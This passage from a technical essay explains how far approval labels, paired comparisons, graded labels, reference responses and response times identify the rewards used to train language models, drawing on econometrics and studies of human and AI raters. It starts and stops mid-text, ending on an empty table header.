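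Chamberlain's proof also covers only two labels per rater. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Mugnier (2020), in *Fixed Effects Binary Choice Models with Three or More Periods*, show that more labels allow a wider family of links, where the odds of approval or the odds of rejection are a sum of several exponentials instead of one. The sum can have two exponentials with three labels per rater, three with four labels, and so on. These links permit skewed noise, but the analyst has to know the exponents in advance. The relative weights are then identified if the features vary continuously.

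The normal link doesn't belong to this family, and Johnson shows that extra labels don't generally solve the problem for it. But he also suggests that the problem would be small, because the normal and logistic curves are so similar that the data should confine the weights to a fairly narrow range. The example of 17 to 1 odds is less serious than it looks, because raters that lenient give the two responses different labels only about 2 percent of the time.

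Zhu tested the assumption of logistic noise on data about whether women in 1,461 American households were in paid work between 1980 and 1988, using the number of children and the husband's income as features. After correction for multiple testing, the model was rejected for 12 of the 36 pairs of years, and each of those pairs combined a year before 1984 with a later one. The model had no term for a general change in women's employment over time, so either such a change or non-logistic noise could explain the rejections. With approval labels, a failed test may likewise result from drifting thresholds rather than the wrong link.

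### Recovering gaps with an unknown link

Chamberlain's result concerns raters who give two labels each. If an analyst could learn how often each rater approves each response, they could use the differences between raters to recover the gaps between rewards without knowing the link. This argument comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory that the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964.

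Take two raters with the following approval rates for three responses.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 60% | 80% | 91% |
| Strict rater | 36% | 60% | 80% |

The lenient rater approves A as often as the strict rater approves B. If both have the same link and noise scale, A must be as far above the lenient threshold as B is above the strict one. The gap between A and B therefore equals the difference between the two thresholds. By the same reasoning, the 80 percent rates imply that the gap between B and C equals that difference, so A, B and C are equally spaced whatever link the raters share.

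With anonymous labels and an unknown link, an analyst could replace every reward by its cube and fit the data equally well. Repeated labels from the same rater rule this out. Suppose one rater has a threshold of 0 and another a threshold of 1, and a response's reward rises from 1 to 2. Cubing the distance from the threshold turns this improvement into 2³ − 1³ = 7 for the first rater and 1³ − 0³ = 1 for the second. No single new reward scale can produce both changes. If rewards and thresholds vary continuously over a wide enough range, only a straight-line transformation gives every rater the same change. The rewards are then identified up to an affine transformation, which is as much as anonymous labels reveal when the link is known.

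The data can also contradict the model, which approval rates from anonymous raters cannot do if the rewards are unrestricted. Suppose rater 1 approves B at least as often as rater 2 approves A, and rater 2 approves C at least as often as rater 3 approves B. Under the model, each comparison is an inequality between rewards minus thresholds, and adding the two implies that rater 1 approves C at least as often as rater 3 approves A. If rater 1 approves C less often than that, no set of rewards and thresholds with a common link can fit the data.

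A person who marks the same answer fifty times will remember the first mark, so the analyst has to learn each rater's strictness from labels on many different responses instead. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) builds on a 2001 proof by Douglas that models with unknown response curves become identified as the number of items grows without limit. These models fix by convention the distribution of the trait that varies between people, which here would be strictness. The result requires far more than two labels per rater, but an AI rater can mark thousands of responses, and can mark the same one repeatedly without remembering it.

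### AI raters on a human scale

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) is the most detailed application of these ideas to AI raters. It uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, whether it dehumanised a group and whether it called for violence. Most questions had five possible answers.

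Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which extends the Rasch model to several questions and more than two answers. For rater j, comment n and question i, the log odds of choosing answer k instead of the next less hateful answer, k − 1, are

θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is the hatefulness of the comment, δ_i the difficulty of the question, α_j the severity of the rater and τ_k the added difficulty of answer k. With only two answers, this is the Rasch model with a threshold of δ_i + α_j + τ_k. A "severe" rater needs more convincing that a comment is hateful, so they flag fewer comments.

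To allow comparison with people, the severity of nine main language models was estimated on 70 heavily rated comments, with the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties fixed at the values estimated from human ratings. All nine models were less severe than the median person. GPT-5.4 was closest, at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27. A difference of 1.27 multiplies the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by about 3.6. Across a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

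They also built a scale from the AI ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916, although the AI raters flagged more comments than people did. But a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the gaps between comments agree. The two scales spaced the questions differently, with those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide much further apart on the AI scale.

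For those same three questions, the hurdles τ_k were out of order. For example, the hurdle for moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" could be lower than the hurdle for reaching "agree". When this happens, at least one middle answer is never the most likely one, so the five answers don't work as five steps on a scale. The AI raters still agreed with one another quite well on the violence question, so agreement between raters doesn't prove that a rating scale works. People had similar trouble with the genocide question, which was reduced to two answers in the corpus.

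The study also tested whether each AI rater had a single severity, as the cancellation requires. Severity varied with the question in 30 of 90 combinations of model and question. The models called comments hate speech more readily than their overall severity implied, but were more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made most models more severe, and the change was significant for four of them. The largest shift, for GPT-OSS 120B, was about 0.6, as large as the range of severities among the eight most severe models.

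The models' severity also depended on which group a comment targeted, in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the models' overall severity implied, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. These results concern hate speech, but similar variation in ratings of the quality of chatbot answers would undermine comparisons across prompts.

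## Do paired comparisons identify more?

Suppose a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and perceives each one's reward with a separate error. The rater picks A when

r_A + s·e_A ≥ r_B + s·e_B

The probability of picking A doesn't depend on the threshold t, so strict and lenient raters are equally likely to pick A if they agree about the rewards and are equally noisy.

In the earlier example of free users and paying customers, the new model's response was 1 unit better but looked 1 unit worse in the approval labels because its raters were stricter. With normal noise and s = 1, either group would prefer the new response 76 percent of the time if it compared the two directly.

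Two labels from the same rater can also remove the threshold, but only when the rater approves exactly one response, whereas every comparison is usable. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 1, one comparison gives about as much information about the gap as two pairs of labels from raters whose threshold lies midway between the responses, or about 25 pairs from raters whose threshold is 4 units lower. Comparisons also work when each rater gives only one judgement.

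With single labels, the analyst has to assume that the noise is symmetric. Paired comparisons also remove the need for this assumption if the two errors are independent and have the same distribution. The difference between the errors is then symmetric around zero, so equally good responses each win half the time.

### The missing level

Subtracting one response's reward from the other's removes the threshold and anything else the two responses share, so adding any function h(x) of the prompt to the rewards leaves every comparison unchanged.

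Suppose two answers to one prompt have rewards of 3 and 2, and two answers to another have rewards of −3 and −4. With a logistic link, raters prefer the better answer 73 percent of the time on both prompts. With a threshold of 0, they would approve the answers to the first prompt 95 and 88 percent of the time, and the answers to the second 5 and 2 percent of the time. A developer with only comparisons can't tell that even the better answer to the second prompt is unacceptable. Approval labels show this even if raters' standards differ between prompts, although "acceptable" then means acceptable by the standard for that prompt.

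Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a version of this result in their paper on KTO, a method for training on good/bad labels. They borrow from prospect theory, in which people value an outcome relative to a reference point z₀, and define the human value of a response as σ(r(x,y) − z₀). They show that two reward functions that differ only by some h(x) imply the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same optimal policy under penalised training, but different human values. The human values differ because σ is strictly increasing, so σ(r + h − z₀) equals σ(r − z₀) only if h is zero.

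This value has the same formula as the probability of approval, with z₀ as the threshold and s = 1, so the theorem means that comparisons don't determine approval rates. The theorem also assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards shift. If people judged each response against the average reward of responses to the same prompt, the reference point would also shift by h(x), and the values would not change.

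Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem helps explain why KTO's lead over direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training on comparisons, was larger with human judges than with AI judges. This explanation is doubtful because the two rewards in the theorem have the same optimal policy. In the ideal case, users would therefore see the same responses whichever one the developer used. The missing level matters more for decisions outside training, such as when to withhold an answer or pass a question to a person.

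### Learning the link from three responses

If the link is unknown, anonymous approval labels identify only the order of the rewards. Comparisons can identify much more. Kallus studies the model

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = Φ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀))

where Φ now stands for any rising curve from 0 to 1, not just the normal one. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and responses affect the choice only through one number, the index, which here is the difference in rewards.

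A language model's policy supplies such an index. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Subtracting one response's reward from another's removes Z(x), and β becomes part of the unknown link function. So if the optimal policy is among the candidates, a developer can search for the policy whose log ratios best explain the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model.

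Suppose raters prefer A to B 70 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time. The reward gap between A and B must then equal the gap between B and C, whatever the link is, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. The rate at which raters prefer A to C therefore gives the link curve's height at twice the original gap. That rate would be 84.5 percent under a logistic link and 85.3 percent under a normal link. An analyst can trace out the whole curve by repeating this with other responses.

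The general argument uses the fact that differences add up. Let u be the gap between A and B, and v the gap between B and C. Suppose a rival set of rewards fits the same comparisons with a different link. Each rival gap must then be an increasing function m of the true gap. Since the rival gaps must add up as well,

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

Reward gaps must still add after a transformation f, so f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions multiply each gap by a positive constant. Cubing the gaps fails, for example, because 1³ + 1³ is 2 while 2³ is 8. The comparisons therefore identify the reward up to one common scale and a separate shift for each prompt.

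An approval label compares every response with the same threshold, so the data contain no reward gaps between responses that could be added together. In a paired comparison, the rival response acts as the threshold, so each new rival provides another one. With repeated labels, raters of different but known strictness also provided several thresholds.

The proof requires at least three responses to a prompt, with raters comparing all three pairs. It also requires that for any possible reward gap and any sufficiently small second gap, some prompt has three responses separated by those gaps. Datasets with two responses per prompt don't meet these conditions. With such a dataset, if raters prefer the better response 90 percent of the time on one prompt and 70 percent on another, the analyst learns that the first gap is larger, but not how much larger.

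All pairs must also share the same noise distribution. If the distribution can vary from pair to pair and only its median is known to be zero, the comparisons identify only the sign of each gap. That still gives the order of the responses to a prompt, whereas single labels under the same assumption identify only which side of the threshold each response is on.

The table compares the two kinds of data under the assumptions that all raters share the same rewards and, except in the third row, that all judgements are equally noisy.

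| Assumptions | What approval labels identify | What comparisons identify |
|---|---|---|
| Known link, one threshold | Every response's distance from the threshold, in noise units | Gaps within each prompt, in noise units |
| Unknown link, one threshold | Order of all responses, across prompts | Gaps within each prompt up to one common unit, given rich support |
| Noise varies between judgements, median zero | Side of the threshold | Order within each prompt |
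| Known link, threshold varies by prompt | Distance from the prompt's own threshold, in noise units | Gaps within each prompt, in noise units |
| Known link, thresholds vary at random between anonymous raters | Order of all responses, and gaps only if the shape of the variation is known | Gaps within each prompt, in noise units |
| Known link, strict raters see different responses | Not even the order | Gaps within each prompt, in noise units |

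### A fixed divergence budget

Neither binary approval labels nor paired comparisons identify the scale of the reward. When the penalty weight β is fixed, that scale affects the policy, as in the earlier example of the machine.

Kallus removes this dependence by fixing a limit κ on the policy's average divergence from the reference policy, instead of fixing β, and maximizing average reward within that limit. The policy that keeps the machine 96.8 percent of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.38 from the reference. With κ = 0.38, the original rewards require β = 0.5 and the doubled rewards require β = 1, and both lead to this policy. In general, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant multiplies the required β by the same constant, so the policy stays the same. Finding β requires only a sample of unlabeled prompts.

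The method works just as well for approval labels when the link is known and all raters share one threshold. Both kinds of data then determine the same policy, so the only benefit of pairing is some protection in case raters differ in strictness. If the link is unknown, the reward gaps matter, and only comparisons can identify them.

The labels don't determine the budget, so we still have to choose it. The method also applies one β to all prompts, which assumes they share the same unit. It therefore doesn't correct for raters who are noisier about some topics than others.

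Kallus simulated the effect of assuming the wrong link, using ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The true link was an equal mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, as if half the raters favoured the first response by a fixed amount and half favoured the second. At a fixed budget, DPO, which assumes a logistic link, obtained less reward as the shift grew. A method that estimated the link from the data did best at every shift. An experiment with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed a similar pattern, but it had only four repetitions, and its "true" rewards came from a reward model.

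### When no reward fits the comparisons

With unrestricted rewards, the threshold-crossing model can fit any set of approval rates, but comparisons can contradict the Bradley-Terry model. For example, if raters usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of rewards can explain those preferences.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for a Bradley-Terry reward, which exists if and only if the log odds of the preferences sum to zero around every cycle of responses. Xing found cyclic patterns larger than sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two language models.

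Limited attention could produce such patterns. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing y₁ over y₀ are

d + k·(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀))

where k is how much attention the rater pays to the relevant difference, and d is a default tendency, such as favouring the first answer or the more familiar format. Both can vary from pair to pair. A 50–50 split might mean that two limericks are equally good, or that one of two legal memos has a serious error that raters rarely find.

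Comparisons alone can't separate the effects of reward, attention and defaults. If raters prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, the log odds are 1. The reward gap could be 1, with full attention (k = 1) and no default. It could also be 4, with a quarter of the attention and no default. B could even be better by 1, with full attention and a default of 2 in favour of A's format. Xing proves that any rewards can fit the data if the defaults can vary. Without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair will fit, so the comparisons identify only the order of the rewards.

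Even that order can be wrong when a developer fits the Bradley-Terry model anyway. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B and A to C 60 percent of the time each, but they notice B's advantage over C much more easily and prefer B 88 percent of the time. The majority prefers the higher-reward response in every pair. But if all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted model ranks the responses by their average win rate, so it puts B first with 64 percent, ahead of A with 60 percent.

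Dropping the comparisons between B and C would rank A first again, so the recovered reward depends on which pairs the developer collects. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves more generally that when no reward fits exactly, the Bradley-Terry fit is the one closest to the true preference probabilities in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

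Paired comparisons can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly without revealing a meaningful reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model holds whenever the winning and losing responses to each prompt come independently from two separate distributions. The recovered reward is then the log of the ratio between a response's probability among winners and its probability among losers. Developers can create such data without collecting any judgments, by pairing a strong model's answers as winners with a weak model's answers as losers. If the strong model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers, the weak model uses them in 20 percent, and the answers are otherwise alike, bullet points raise the reward by 2.77. This reward measures how much a response resembles the strong model's answers.

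Pairing doesn't prevent errors caused by differences in taste between raters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which some users mildly prefer one option and others strongly prefer the alternative. If 70 percent of users give option 1 a utility of 1, the rest give it −10, and everyone gives the alternative 0, the average utility of option 1 is −2.3. Users still choose it 51 percent of the time, so the fitted model ranks it first. Making the minority's dislike stronger would hardly change the data, because those users already reject option 1 almost every time. Approval labels with a threshold of 0 would give the same 51 percent and the same wrong ranking.

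Aouad and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of normally distributed features, the standard fit averages users' feature weights, counting each user in proportion to the variance of their choices. Users with strong preferences choose more predictably, so they count less in the average.

Their remedy is to choose the reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, much like maximum score. If tastes are symmetrically distributed around their average, the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility, so this recovers the correct order. In simulations with AI personas modelled on real people, the remedy cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. It wouldn't help in the example above, where tastes are far from symmetric and the majority chooses option 1.

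### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

The table assumes that raters apply the same reward in both formats. Several experiments have tested this assumption, mostly with numerical ratings. A developer can turn these ratings into approval labels by counting everything above some score as good.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual responses, and separate pairwise comparisons of the same responses with "equal" as an option. The two formats disagreed on 59 percent of 500 pairs judged by people and 58 percent of 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14 percent of the human pairs and 9 percent of the AI pairs.

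Still, among the pairs with a winner in both formats, the winners differed about a third of the time for people and slightly more often for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ordinary noise could explain much of this. When a fourth person repeated comparisons that three others had made, their agreement with the majority was only 63 percent, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. The disputed pairs were also closer in quality than the others. But annotators' explanations suggest that some of the disagreement was systematic, because the annotators weighted qualities such as accuracy and density of information differently in the two formats.

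In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight language models to judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting changed which answer the models preferred in about 35 percent of cases when they compared the answers, but in only 9 percent when they scored each answer separately.

The lower figure doesn't prove that scores are more accurate, because a coarse scale can miss real changes as well as irrelevant ones. In a second test, the correct result was always a tie, because the judges assessed only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and both responses in each pair followed all of them. Separate scores tied 85 to 93 percent of the time. Judges comparing the two responses directly could declare a tie but did so only 2 to 7 percent of the time, and they tended to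 favour the version with the irrelevant feature. In the threshold-crossing model, assertiveness had a larger weight in the reward when the judge saw two answers together.

A verdict that changes when the comparison is repeated is weaker evidence of a problem than a biased verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners between responses whose scores differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, respectively, and that the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated. The Bradley-Terry model predicts such reversals when two responses have nearly equal rewards. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly argues that the close pairs that dominate measures of inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking.

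Some apparent contradictions are also compatible with a single reward. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a judge as inconsistent if they call A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. A judge who calls any gap below 1 a tie would do this if A were 0.6 units better than B and B were 0.6 better than C.

One weakness of ratings is that they bunch together. In tests of 12 AI judges on 5,000 prompts, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10, while some judges gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Good/bad labels would lose more detail than ratings do. About 80 percent of the responses in Bansal and colleagues' data scored above 4 out of 7. If a developer counted those as good, both responses would get the same label in at least 60 percent of pairs.

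The format people use to evaluate responses can also decide which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model. They measured how often people preferred the chosen responses to those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated each response separately, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points, so the large advantage of training on comparisons disappeared.

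## Which extra labels fix the level and the scale?

Approval labels measure how far each reward is from the approval threshold, in units of the labeling noise, but the threshold and the size of the noise are both unknown. Comparisons measure only the differences between rewards, also in units of noise. More labels of either kind won't determine the level or the scale, but other kinds of data can.

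The missing information matters when a developer has to trade improvements on one prompt against improvements on another. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous dose in a medical answer, and another improves the wording of two limericks. Raters who compare the models prompt by prompt will prefer the second model on two of the three prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only such comparisons can reliably find the model people most prefer. They argue that developers need cardinal feedback, which records how good a response is and not just whether raters prefer it to another.

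### Two thresholds for each response

Suppose that raters' impressions of a response follow a normal curve with mean r and standard deviation s, and that both can differ between responses. A response with a large s divides opinion. The probability that a rater prefers one response to another is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. As before, comparisons leave the zero point and the unit open. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, both can even differ from prompt to prompt.

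*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* removes the ambiguity with two approval labels per response, at thresholds t₁ and t₂, where t₂ is higher. For example, a rater could say whether an answer is at least acceptable, and also whether it is excellent. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values that the inverse normal curve gives for the two approval rates. Then (r − t₁)/s = z₁ and (r − t₂)/s = z₂, and solving these equations gives

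s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

r = t₁ + s·z₁

Here are two responses, with thresholds at 0 and 1.

| | Passes the threshold at 0 | Passes the threshold at 1 | Standard deviation s | Mean r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Response B | 84% | 69% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An analyst with only the lower threshold would see no difference between A and B. Adding the upper threshold shows that B is better on average and more divisive.

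The estimated mean depends on the assumption of a normal curve, especially for responses far above both thresholds. If a response passes the two thresholds 99 and 95 percent of the time, its mean is 3.4 under the normal curve and 2.8 under the logistic. Small errors in the rates can also change the estimate. If the second rate were 96 percent instead of 95, the mean under the normal curve would be 4.0.

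The thresholds also set the zero point and the unit. Calling them 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1 would multiply every reward by 10, but a scale based on thresholds is still better than one measured in units of noise. If experts and crowd workers mean the same thing by "acceptable" and "excellent", an analyst can compare the rewards fitted to each group's labels, even if one group is much noisier.

The paper's experiments used four datasets of comparisons on which annotators often disagreed. These had no suitable approval labels, so the researchers made some using scores from either Skywork, an openly available reward model, or DeepSeek language models used as judges. A response passed the lower threshold if its score was above the 25th percentile, and the upper threshold if above the 75th.

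The researchers then tested how often the trained reward models picked the better of two responses on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The table gives results for those built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Normal model, comparisons only | Normal model with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

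On PPE-P, another benchmark, the gains were small for both datasets. With MultiPref, accuracy was 60.4 percent for Bradley-Terry and between 60.5 and 61.3 percent with two thresholds.

These results are only weak evidence that the improvement came from fixing the level and scale, because picking the better of two responses requires only their order. The extra labels also carried information from capable judges, which none of the competing methods received. Skywork scores 93.1 percent on RewardBench by itself, so the new models may have improved by learning from it. Because a judge's score for a given response was essentially fixed, the response either always passed a given threshold or always failed it. The fitted standard deviation may therefore partly reflect how hard the judge's scores are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

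A simulation with known rewards is a more direct test. The model with two thresholds recovered both the means and the standard deviations better than the model trained on comparisons alone. It still did better with up to 40 percent of the threshold labels corrupted.

### Thresholds set at random

If an experimenter varies the threshold at random over a wide range, the analyst doesn't need to know the shape of the noise. Economists call such a variable a special regressor. *Semiparametric Qualitative Response Model Estimation with Unknown Heteroskedasticity or Instrumental Variables* (Lewbel, 1999) uses one to build an estimator that resembles ordinary least squares and allows the noise to differ between cases.

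Lewbel, McFadden and Linton (2011), in *Estimating features of a distribution from binomial data*, apply the idea to surveys about public goods, such as protecting an endangered species. The experimenter chooses a cost for each person and asks whether they would support the measure at that cost. The share of people who say yes at a cost of $50 is the share who value the measure at more than $50. Varying the cost therefore traces out the whole distribution of values, in dollars.

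A developer could ask raters whether they would pay a given price for an answer. Suppose everyone would accept it for free, 70 percent would pay 10 cents, 40 percent would pay 20 cents, 10 percent would pay 30 cents, and nobody would pay 40 cents. The average value is the area under the curve of acceptance rate against price, which is 17 cents if straight lines join the points.

The same idea works for rewards that can be negative. Suppose the experimenter draws the threshold t uniformly between −L and L, and the rater's impression of the response, r + s·e, always lies within that range. For a given error e, the chance that the threshold falls below the rater's impression is (L + r + s·e)/(2L). If the errors average zero, then averaging over them gives

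P(good) = (L + r)/(2L)

and therefore r = L·(2·P(good) − 1). The reward is a straight-line function of the approval rate, whatever the shape of the noise.

With a fixed threshold, assuming that the noise averages zero was useless. Response A, with a reward of −1, got 80 percent approval, and response B, with a reward of 1, got 20 percent. If the threshold instead varied between −10 and 10, raters would approve A 45 percent of the time and B 55 percent, and the formula would return the correct rewards. *Identification and information in monotone binary models* (Magnac and Maurin, 2007) proves that this works for rewards that are weighted sums of features, if the threshold has a wide enough range and is unrelated to the noise.

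One drawback is that most of the thresholds are far from the response's reward, so each label is less informative. In this example, 100 labels on a response would yield an estimate of its reward with a standard error of about 1, and reducing that to 0.1 would take 10,000 labels.

The range is also often a problem. Magnac and Maurin show that approval has to run from 0 to 100 percent as the threshold varies, which they admit is restrictive. Parsons and Myers, in *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, discuss surveys in which, for example, 20 percent or more of people still say yes at the highest prices. The average value then depends on how much more those people would have paid, which the survey didn't measure. The median is still identified, and Magnac and Maurin show that the average can be too if the tails of the noise are assumed to have a form of symmetry.

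The threshold must also not change the rater's opinion of the response. For example, a high price might make an answer seem more valuable. Asking raters to "be stricter" wouldn't work, because nobody knows how far each rater's threshold would rise. Prices have their own unit, but an average in cents gives more weight to raters who can afford to pay more. An alternative is to ask whether the rater would rather have this answer now or wait a set number of minutes for an expert's.

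### Graded labels

A rater who chooses among "bad", "acceptable" and "excellent" applies two thresholds, or cut-points, in one judgement. Scales with more grades have more thresholds. The analyst can use two of them to set the zero point and the unit, but has to estimate the positions of the rest.

A fourth grade also allows the kind of test that Bond and Lang applied to happiness surveys. Suppose raters place response A, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, in a new top grade 16 percent of the time. Under the normal curve, the third cut-point must be at 2. Response B has a mean of 2, so raters should give it the top grade half the time. If they give it that grade only 30 percent of the time, either the normal curve is wrong or raters use different cut-points for A and B.

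Some datasets contain graded comparisons, in which a rater says how much better one response is than the other. These grades give information about the size of the gaps between rewards but not about their level, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers often choose the value of each grade by hand. In one version of the Bradley-Terry loss, "significantly better" corresponds to a margin of 3, "better" to 2, "slightly better" to 1 and "negligibly better" to 0.

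Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the cut-points from the data instead. They prove that if swapping the two responses simply reverses the grade, the cut-points must be symmetric around zero. This fixes the zero point for the gaps, but the scale is harder to fix. If a reward model is flexible enough to place every training example in the correct grade, multiplying all its rewards and cut-points by 2 always improves the fit, because the model becomes more confident about labels it already gets right. The best-fitting scale is therefore infinite. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty on large cut-points, so the strength of the penalty helps determine the scale.

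In their experiments, symmetric learned cut-points beat all three hand-set methods on RewardBench in three of six combinations of dataset and base model. They predicted the exact grade, out of seven possible grades, for 29.7 percent of 448 test comparisons and came within one grade for 72.5 percent. The best figures for the hand-set methods, with cut-points fitted afterwards, were 16.1 and 48.7 percent.

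Learned cut-points therefore capture something about preference strength, but RewardBench scores can't show whether the cut-points are in the right places. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted anywhere from a quarter to all of the training labels by one grade, the average score stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the original labels.

### Reference responses

Graded labels and double thresholds both assume that raters share the same standards. A developer can check this by asking every group of raters to label the same few reference responses, which work like anchoring vignettes in surveys. Gary King and colleagues introduced anchoring vignettes in 2004 with a survey about political influence in China and Mexico. Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents. But everyone also rated descriptions of imaginary people with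 varying amounts of influence, and adjusting for those ratings reversed the order of the two countries.

The method can also correct the earlier example, in which 69 percent of free users approved the old model's response and only 31 percent of paying customers approved the new model's. The new response was actually 1 unit better. Suppose both groups also label the same reference response, and 84 percent of free users and 16 percent of paying customers approve it. With normal noise and s = 1, the old response is 0.5 units above the free users' threshold and the reference is 1 unit above it, so the old response is 0.5 units worse than the reference. The new response is 0.5 units below the paying customers' threshold and the reference is 1 unit below it, so the new response is 0.5 units better than the reference. Adding the two differences gives the true gap of 1 unit, and the analyst doesn't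 need to know which individual gave which label.

With a second reference response, we could detect differences in noise, because the gap between the two references can serve as a common unit. Typos served this purpose in the comparison of code and political answers.

This use of references depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means raters apply the same threshold to the references as to everything else. It fails if raters recognise the references as a test and judge them more carefully. Vignette equivalence means everyone perceives the references in the same way, apart from random noise. It fails if, for example, paying customers dislike the reference's style and so value it 1 unit less than free users do. The analyst will then mistake this difference in taste for strictness and estimate a gap of 2 between the old and new responses instead of 1.

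Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions in 2011, using older English people's ratings of their own physical and cognitive functioning. They rejected response consistency by comparing the ratings with objective measures of functioning, although they did not reject it for cognitive functioning under a weaker test. They also rejected vignette equivalence, because different kinds of people perceived different gaps between the same two vignettes.

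Response consistency is more plausible for language models' answers than for the health surveys, because the references can look just like the other responses. In the surveys, people had to apply the same standard to themselves as to a stranger in a short description. Consistency can also fail for AI raters, since Sachdeva and Boudol found that these raters' severity often depended on which group a comment targeted. Vignette equivalence is harder to defend when raters have different tastes.

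### Response times

Response times can help identify the strength of preferences when raters are anonymous and have different tastes. Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person's evidence moves up and down at random until it reaches b or −b, and the person then chooses the corresponding option. The drift v, the average movement per second, is the difference in utility between the options. The probability of choosing the better option is σ(2bv), so choices alone identify only the product of b and v.

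The average time to decide is (b/v)·tanh(bv), where b is the rater's level of caution and v is the strength of their preference. Suppose a hasty rater has b = 1 and v = 1, and a cautious one has b = 2 and v = 0.5. Both choose the better option 88 percent of the time, but the hasty rater takes 0.76 seconds on average and the cautious one takes 3.05 seconds, so we can tell from the times whose preference is stronger.

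*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to estimate the average utility difference in a population, even if each person makes only one choice. It assumes everyone has the same b and estimates b from the fastest decisions, which depend mainly on how far the evidence has to travel. It then converts each choice and its response time into an estimate of that person's drift. Each estimate is noisy, but their average approaches the population's average drift as the number of people grows.

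Decision times could correct the mistake in Aouad and colleagues' example, where choices hid a minority's strong dislike of an option. If b is 0.5, the model gives the same choice probabilities, but users who dislike the option decide more than four times as fast as the others, which shows how strong their dislike is.

The scale still depends on a convention, because the model sets the amount of random movement per second to 1 for everyone. Assuming that everyone has the same b is also a strong assumption. Echenique and colleagues show that if b differs between people, their estimate converges to the smallest b in the population, and one choice per person is not enough to correct this.

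Reading time is another difficulty. The method can estimate and subtract a reading time that is the same for everyone, but Echenique and colleagues leave random reading times to future work.

The evidence from real choices is limited. Echenique and colleagues estimated the average weights that 98 people placed on money and delay, using 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, their estimate using response times was about 4 degrees from the target direction, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for a method that ignored response times. They tested only the relative weights, so the results don't show whether response times recover the scale.

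With approval labels, the drift would be the reward minus the rater's threshold. Response times could then show how strongly people approve or disapprove on average, but they would not separate the reward from the threshold.

### Cost and assumptions

| Extra data | What it identifies | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
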